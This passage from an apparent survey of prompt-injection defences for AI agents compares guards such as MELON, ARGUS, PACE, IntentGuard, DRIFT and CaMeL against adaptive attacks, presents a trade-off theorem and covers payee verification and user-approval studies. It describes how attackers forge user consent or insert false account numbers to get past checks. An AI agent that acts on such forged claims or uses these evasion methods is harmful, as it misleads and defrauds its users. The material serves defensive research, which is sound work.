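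The successful emails mostly falsified the user's permission, which is the transmission principle in this theory. The most common method was a forged earlier message from the user. If the assistant rejected a broad claim of consent, the attacker narrowed the claim to fit the exact action. The assistant identified the attempted injection in an unrevised email, but after reading the revised version, it described the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated".

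The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, succeeding in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore practise on one model and attack another, where attempts might be more expensive or more likely to attract attention.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran a second version in which the attacker could argue that a reply was legitimate but could not forge quotations or claim earlier agreement. For example, it could argue that silence would harm the user. These attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of cases with GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat this result as qualitative. It still suggests that forging permission works better than arguing for an action on its merits, at least against Claude.

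These tests targeted an assistant with one tool, `send_email`, and no separate guard with several checks, so the results measure how well an agent's own judgement holds up. A separate guard could detect that the user had asked for a summary and had never written the quoted message if it received the user's request directly from the harness. If it relied on the email's account of the conversation instead, it could make the same mistake as the assistant.

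### Adaptive tests of the checks themselves

Several designers have run harder tests on their own guards, including Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), who present IntentGuard in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. IntentGuard makes the agent's model list the instructions it intends to follow, then uses text matching to find where each one came from. If an instruction came from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either alerts the user or hides that passage and runs the model again.

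The table gives attack success rates with each guard in place.

| Guard | Tested by | What the attacker knew or used | Tries | Static attacks | Adaptive or harder attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Nasr and colleagues | No knowledge of MELON | Large search budget | 0.32% in its designers' test | 76% |
| MELON | Nasr and colleagues | The paper and code | Large search budget | 0.32% in its designers' test | 95% |
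| ARGUS | Its designers | The full design and a record of how ARGUS handled each original attack | One final rewrite per case | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| PACE | Its designers | The agent's calls and the guard's decisions and reasons | Up to 50 runs per case | 0% | 0 of 30 |
| IntentGuard, Qwen3-32B | Its designers | The agent's reasoning and list of instructions | Repeated rewriting | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| IntentGuard, gpt-oss-20B | Its designers | The agent's reasoning and list of instructions | Repeated rewriting | 5.1% | 10.4% |
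| AgentSentry | Its designers | Attacks that used delays, memory or several sources | 96 longer workflows | 0 of 949 | 11 of 96 |
| DRIFT | Ma and colleagues | Only the number of successes | Six rounds | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The figures for MELON and AgentSentry need particular care. MELON's static figure comes from a different agent model and a version with an extra defensive prompt. AgentSentry's two figures come from different sets of tasks, so longer tasks as well as better attacks may explain the increase.

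Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS against well-informed attackers. They gave the four people who had written the original attacks all of ARGUS's prompts and rules, along with its reasons for blocking each attack. The writers revised each attack to defeat the component that had stopped it. The researchers then ran each final version once, without continuing to revise the failed ones as a search would.

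Most of the increase came from attacks in messages that hand work from one agent to another. The success rate for these attacks rose from one in 40 (2.5%) to six in 40 (15.0%), while none of the other seven types exceeded 7.5%. Weng and colleagues explain that a handoff naturally contains claims about what the user wanted and authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker also forged claims of this kind more often than any other.

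PACE's test allowed many more tries but covered a narrower range of attacks. Li and colleagues selected 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goal required a call outside the user's authority. A language model proposed new attacks after seeing the agent's calls and, for each blocked call, the first requirement it had failed. Without a guard, 21 of the 30 attacks succeeded, nine of them only after the model had rewritten the original text. With PACE, none succeeded, and the guard blocked all 157 attempts to make the attacker's call. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from 0% to 11.4%.

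The adaptive test's restriction to calls outside the user's authority matters more than its sample size. When Li and colleagues checked all 629 AgentDojo cases, 375 of the attackers' goals failed PACE's authority check and 254 passed. In banking, 84 of 144 passed. The adaptive test excluded every case whose goal passed, and all banking cases. It is therefore much stronger evidence that PACE can stop an email to a stranger than that it can stop a payment to a false account for Alice.

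To get past IntentGuard, an attacker had to make the agent carry out an instruction without listing it. On AgentDojo, repeatedly rewriting the attack roughly doubled its success rate, but the rate stayed far below the 72.3% and 73.1% that the same kind of attack reached without a guard. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, IntentGuard cut the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3-32B from 100% to 8.5%.

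IntentGuard asks for the list before the model reasons about the task and again afterwards. When Kang and colleagues tested the lists separately, the attack succeeded in about 30% of cases with only the first and just under 20% with only the second. Using both brought the rate below 10%. The lists still aren't fully reliable, because the model followed 10.9% of the instructions in the test without listing them during these attacks.

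These tests are more useful than static ones, but designers may stop searching for weaknesses too soon. Ma and colleagues recount that the same problem arose in image recognition, where researchers broke 13 defences that their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks. But Nasr and colleagues note that designers are often best placed to find weaknesses. They recommend that designers try to break their own defences by hand and then make it easy for others to try.

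### AutoDojo's re-test of ten defences

Ma and colleagues built an automatic attacker to make such tests easier to repeat. It works as follows:

1. It starts with existing attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed.
2. A language model examines the ranking, guesses what kind of defence is active and recommends a change.
3. The model writes a new attack, usually by revising or combining earlier ones.
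4. The software runs this attack on several user tasks that read the same email or document, then adds it to the ranking.

After six rounds, the software keeps the most successful new attack. The attacker doesn't know which defence it faces or what a particular user will request. It knows only how many attacks succeeded, which a thief might learn by counting payments to an account.

The researchers tested ten defences, including DRIFT, Progent and CaMeL. Their group includes designers of DRIFT, PIGuard and a guard called ROPE, so the test is not independent for those three, though it is for Progent and CaMeL.

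Guards that limit the agent's actions held up better than classifiers. Attack success against DRIFT more than doubled with each of the three agents in the main test but never exceeded 9.0%. DRIFT uses a language model to decide whether text conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to mislead that model with better wording. With GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded only 7.7% of the time against Progent, no real gain over the static attack.

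CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording an email doesn't change its source, so it doesn't help an attacker get past a correctly written provenance policy. ROPE has the same advantage because it blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content rather than the user. Both guards would have trouble with Alice's genuine account number, since it also comes from an email.

This protection often reduced utility. CaMeL caused the largest loss with four of the five agent models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent lowered utility by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, where agents have to adjust their plans, two agents completed less than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a guard.

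Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests state the action and every value. Others, like Alice's, state the action but leave a value to an email or file. The most open ones leave the action itself to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request left the action open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the static attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the request was fully stated, 63.9% where it lacked a value and 87.5% where it left the action open. With PIGuard and rewritten attacks, the success rate was 17.3% for fully stated requests and 54.2% for those that left the action open. The figures for open actions are imprecise because they come from only four user tasks and 24 attacked cases.

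Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. For many of the most open requests, however, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read information, so neither the attacker nor the user could make the agent change anything.

### Tampering with the task

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that change the result of the user's task instead of adding another task. In one example, the user asks the agent to resolve a buyer's refund dispute and to use the platform's order record to determine the amount. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence meant to make the agent pay $1,074.99.

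An attack can misrepresent the goal by putting a request for the larger amount in the evidence. It can also misrepresent a rule, the available actions, the consequences of a smaller refund, the meaning of the recorded amount, or the amount currently authorised. The researchers wrote attacks for 90 cases, including 1,343 that each misrepresent one of these things and 90 that combine several. Every user request specifies which source should determine the disputed decision, so the agent can find the right answer.

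The tests covered seven defences with five agent models. The attack figures in this table are averages over the models. The columns for a false goal and a false state each include only attacks that falsify that element alone.

| Defence | All attacks | False goal | False state | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
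| DRIFT, text removal only | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full system | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent provided almost no protection here, although it did well against AutoDojo's attacks. The buyer's attack uses the refund tool that the task already needs, and the agent has to find the amount while it works. In a closer analysis of two agent models, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls the agents proposed. None of those blocks came from a rule about which tools the agent could use.

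ARGUS let through more attacks and had lower utility than in its designers' own tests. Repeating the user's request after every tool result was nearly as effective against these attacks and left the agent more useful. This suggests that ARGUS's extra checks add little when an attacker states a plausible but false fact. Repetition is still not a secure defence, since Nasr and colleagues' search defeated it more than 95% of the time.

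DRIFT's text remover shows why static tests can miss this weakness. In the same closer analysis, it completely removed 78–85% of the attacks that falsified the goal, but only 26–34% of those that falsified the current state or the meaning of a record. Attacks that falsify the goal resemble ordinary injections, while the others read like information the agent might need.

This benchmark independently re-tests the guards, but its attacks aren't fully adaptive. Zhang and colleagues rewrote attacks for up to three rounds to avoid detection by a separate model that saw only the document, not by the guards. Attacks on the goal were still among the easiest to detect. An attacker who received feedback from ARGUS or DRIFT might do better.

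### Whether more signals help

Adding another check makes an attack harder only if the attacker has to falsify something else to pass it. The table applies this rule to an email in which a stranger poses as Alice and gives a false account number. The last column assumes that Alice's real email isn't in the agent's context.

| Check | What the attacker has to falsify | Is the forged email enough? |
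|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The appearance of the text, so that it reads as ordinary information | Yes |
| Goal check, such as Task Shield | The link between the call and the user's request | Yes, because the user did ask to pay Alice 80 euros |
| Evidence check, such as ARGUS | A record that supports the account number | Yes, if the guard accepts the email as genuine |
| Hidden-request test, such as MELON | The result of the masked run | Yes, because a bare account number gives the agent nothing to do in that run |
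| List of instructions, such as IntentGuard | The model's account of what it is following | Yes, because the email contains no instruction to list |
| Sender authentication | Alice's identity as the sender | No |
| Account in a trusted directory | The directory entry | No |

The forged email passes five checks because none of them verifies who wrote it. The forged invoice in Weng and colleagues' adaptive test got past ARGUS in the same way.

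Checks on disclosures depend on different facts, such as whether the user consented. To make the agent tell Alice about the clinic, an attacker could forge the user's consent. If the guard accepted the forgery, the disclosure would appear to fit privacy norms and serve the user's goal. Comparing the claimed consent with the harness's record of the user's real messages would expose the forgery.

Multiplying the miss rates of combined checks is misleading when attackers adapt. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of static attacks together miss only 1% of them. That figure measures how rare successful attacks are in the test set, but an adaptive attacker can search for one that passes both checks and then use it every time.

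Nasr and colleagues found that stacking classifiers didn't solve the problem, since their attacks got past several at once. Similarly, when Li and colleagues tested PACE's parts, the full system was no more secure than the best smaller combination. The search against PACE probably failed because PACE bases permission on the user's authenticated request, which an attacker can't rewrite by changing an email.

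Additional checks can still help by placing conflicting demands on the attacker. Ma and colleagues' attacking model became less persuasive when it focused on avoiding PIGuard. Weng and colleagues similarly argue that in an attack on ARGUS, the same text must look ordinary, support the harmful value and stay within the user's task. These demands probably make attacks that add a new task harder to write, but they are a much weaker obstacle to the attack on Alice's payment, where a single false account number in an ordinary-looking email can meet all three.

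## What no guard can settle from the evidence it has

Fei and colleagues' bound on forged notices applies to guards that see only text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a more general version for any action and any set of checks.

### The trade-off theorem

Let w be the true state of the world, including facts the guard can't see, and let a be an action, such as a payment. The label ok(w, a) is 1 if the action is appropriate in that state and 0 otherwise. The guard receives an observation O(w), which contains the evidence it has verified and the claims it hasn't. Its policy π(o, a) is the probability that it allows action a after observing o.

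Take two states, w⁺ and w⁻, that meet these conditions:

- The action is right in w⁺ and wrong in w⁻, so ok(w⁺, a) = 1 and ok(w⁻, a) = 0.
- An attacker can produce the unverified claims in w⁻ by changing only what the attacker controls, and nothing the guard has verified rules them out.
- The guard observes the same thing in both states, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

Then, for every policy,

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1.

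The first term is the probability that the guard allows the action in the bad state, and the second is the probability that it blocks the action in the good state. Both states give the same observation o, so the guard allows the action with the same probability p = π(o, a) in each. The two terms are therefore p and 1 − p, which sum to 1.

Suppose an email that appears to come from Alice gives an account number ending in 417. Either Alice wrote it and the account is hers, or an attacker wrote the same words and the account is the attacker's. If the guard allows payments requested this way 30% of the time, it allows 30% of the payments to the attacker and blocks 70% of the payments to Alice. Lowering the first figure to 5% raises the second to 95%. A guard that always gives the same verdict on this email will be wrong in one of the two cases.

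The theorem doesn't say which error is worse. Let q be the share of such emails that are forged, L the cost of paying the attacker and B the cost of blocking Alice. The expected cost per email is then

q·p·L + (1 − q)(1 − p)·B.

The expected loss is linear in p, so a guard that allows 30% of these payments never does better than the better of two fixed rules, always allowing or always blocking. If L is 80 euros and B is one euro's worth of inconvenience, blocking loses less on average once more than one in 81 of these emails is forged. But an attacker can raise that share by sending more forged emails.

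### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm defines an appropriate action. Further verification can also remove a pair. For example, if a trusted source tells the guard whose account it is, the two observations differ and the theorem no longer applies. A corollary extends the result to every set of verification tools, but only by assuming that each set leaves at least one such pair.

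The argument for "always" is therefore informal. Attackers can invent any number of contexts, and each verification method covers only some of them. For example, an agent that knows exactly who sent a warning that an important client is about to leave may still be unable to check whether the warning is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such cases to become more common as agents become more autonomous. That is plausible, but they don't measure how often the cases occur.

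Their adaptive attack succeeded 96.7% of the time, but it doesn't settle this either, because it relied mostly on forged user messages that the harness's own record would expose. The "may" in the title matters because the claim is a forecast about deployments, and the theorem alone doesn't establish it.

The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to language models, so a human bookkeeper with the same email faces the same trade-off. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a trusted contact or take over their account to commit fraud. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime reports, recorded $3 billion in losses from it in 2025. CyberScoop reports that most of that fraud went through wire transfers. Businesses defend themselves by gathering more evidence before they pay, and a guard can also gather more evidence before it allows a tool call.

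### Knowing who wrote the email

Email already has some authentication. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2025) describes a protocol that receiving mail systems can use to check whether a message is authorized to use the domain in its "From" address, the part after the @ sign. This stops a stranger from putting Alice's address in the "From" line, provided the owner of her domain has adopted the protocol and the user's mail system acts on the result. But the protocol validates the domain, not the person writing, so an attacker can still register a similar-looking domain and pass the check, or break into Alice's account and write from there.

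The user's messages are easier to authenticate because the harness receives them directly. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, marks each user prompt with a hash of its content and origin, much like the tags in Fei and colleagues' remedy.

Knowing who made a statement doesn't show whether it is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested this with agents that choose between two software packages. In each of 72 pairs, one publisher's description included a false claim about the competing package, for example that its developers had stopped work on it. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package all 72 times. The researchers then attached a valid signature to that package, which only established who had published it. The agent still chose the package 69 times, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

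Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a given subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce the end of a competitor's. A guard can often check this by looking up who owns what, without finding out whether the claim is true. In their tests, a check of this kind stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and deleting the offending sentences lowered this to 10.3%. Just telling the model who had made each claim had no effect, because the agent repeated the attribution and then relied on the claim anyway.

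Under this rule, Alice may give her own account number but may not state that the user has agreed to pay Ben. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't help when speakers lie about themselves. If an attacker takes over Alice's mail account and sends a false account number, the message appears to be Alice giving her own number, so it passes both the authentication check and the standing check.

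### Checking a claim against a trusted record

A bank can supply evidence that doesn't depend on the email. Since 9 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer verification of payee, which checks the intended payee's name against the account number before the payment goes out. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that when the payer starts a transfer, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank, which answers that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that it can't verify the name. After a near match, the payer sees the name on the account. According to the European Central Bank, EU countries outside the euro area have until July 2027 to introduce the check.

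This check is aimed at the attack on Alice's payment. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes fraudsters who give the name of a payee the victim knows but replace the account number with one they choose. The Latvian central bank's service handled 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed such checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. These answers are self-reported and cover all errors, including typing mistakes, so they don't measure how much fraud the service stopped.

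The check lets the agent distinguish the two states in the theorem, because it returns a match for Alice's name on the real account and normally doesn't on the attacker's, however convincing the email is. After a mismatch, the harness itself should stop the payment. If it only passes the result to the model, the attacker can explain the mismatch in advance, for example by writing that the account is in a partner's name. That explanation is sometimes true, so a guard that considers it faces the theorem's problem again, because it can't verify the new claim.

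A matching name also doesn't show that the user owes the money. If a forged email gives Alice's real account but claims the debt is 90 euros, the bank still reports a match. No bank or mail provider has a record of whether the user wants Alice to know about the clinic.

### Asking the user

The user can answer that last question immediately, but a user who has only the email has no more evidence about the account number than the guard does.

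Asking the user also works only if the user reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections are surely about a plan's quality and not its safety, but the gap suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. In the same data, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

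*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

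| Design | Prompts per person | Time per person | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 66.8% | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, so every failure happened because a person approved one. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

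These people did add information. Participants who had to approve each action let through 40.4% of the overreaching ones and stopped 5.9% of the necessary ones. The two error rates add up to 46.3%, compared with the 100% that the theorem requires when good and bad cases look the same. Yan points out that an action outside the task may be one the participant wanted, so not every approval of an overreaching action was a mistake. But a session lasted only a few minutes, and 7 of 18 actions were overreaching, far more than most users would see. Attention would probably fall further over a working day, as it did in Anthropic's study of planted commands.

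User review can fail partly because of how prompts are worded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

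A guard should also not rely too heavily on past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. A guard that infers the authorised scope from past answers could therefore mistake approvals given by a tired user for lasting permission. Users may not notice the problem themselves, since *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that lapses in oversight often happen without the user's awareness.

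### Leaking no more than a reference agent

If a guard can't always determine whether an action is appropriate, its designers can instead try to prove relative security, which is easier. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same guard, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing that the reference agent couldn't also have revealed.

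More exactly, an agent leaks a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker can send the same input in two runs, one with each secret, and see different results. Relative security requires

Leaks(real agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent),

where both agents start with the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker's input to the reference may differ from the input to the real agent.

Suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. The agent has exceeded its authority but is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the injection also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent fails the test, since no email would make the reference send that. The test uses the task's normal behaviour in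 place of a written privacy policy, so nobody has to decide which disclosures are appropriate.

Dongol proves that a simple guard, called a fence, achieves this. As soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call and never restores them. The proof covers every fixed plan, however the attacker words the injection. It assumes that each injection causes a single call, that neither the secrets nor the guard's answers affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

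Once the agent had read its mail, a guard that covers payments and email would stop it from paying Alice or writing to her, so it would fail a task like hers. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same guard and fails too, so even a guard that blocks everything passes the test.

User approval can keep a tool available, but it has to cover the exact call. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, but the approval permits the next use of the sending tool whatever the message says. An injected instruction then makes the agent use that approval to send private data before the reply. If the approval covers only the exact text, nothing else can go out. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn something, because if the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the reply leaves slightly early.

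The standard definition also permits some disclosures that most users would call leaks. Suppose an outsider may guess a secret number and the reference agent answers only "right" or "wrong". If an injection makes the real agent send the whole number, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, some guess would have made the reference agent answer differently. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret.

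The framework requires a trusted component to fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, so it doesn't cover the many agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. It also leaves out injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, which includes most theft of money. The false account number isn't an instruction, so a reference agent that takes the number from the email would pay the attacker too. Likewise, if the reference agent copies the clinic appointment into its email to Alice, the real agent is allowed to do the same.
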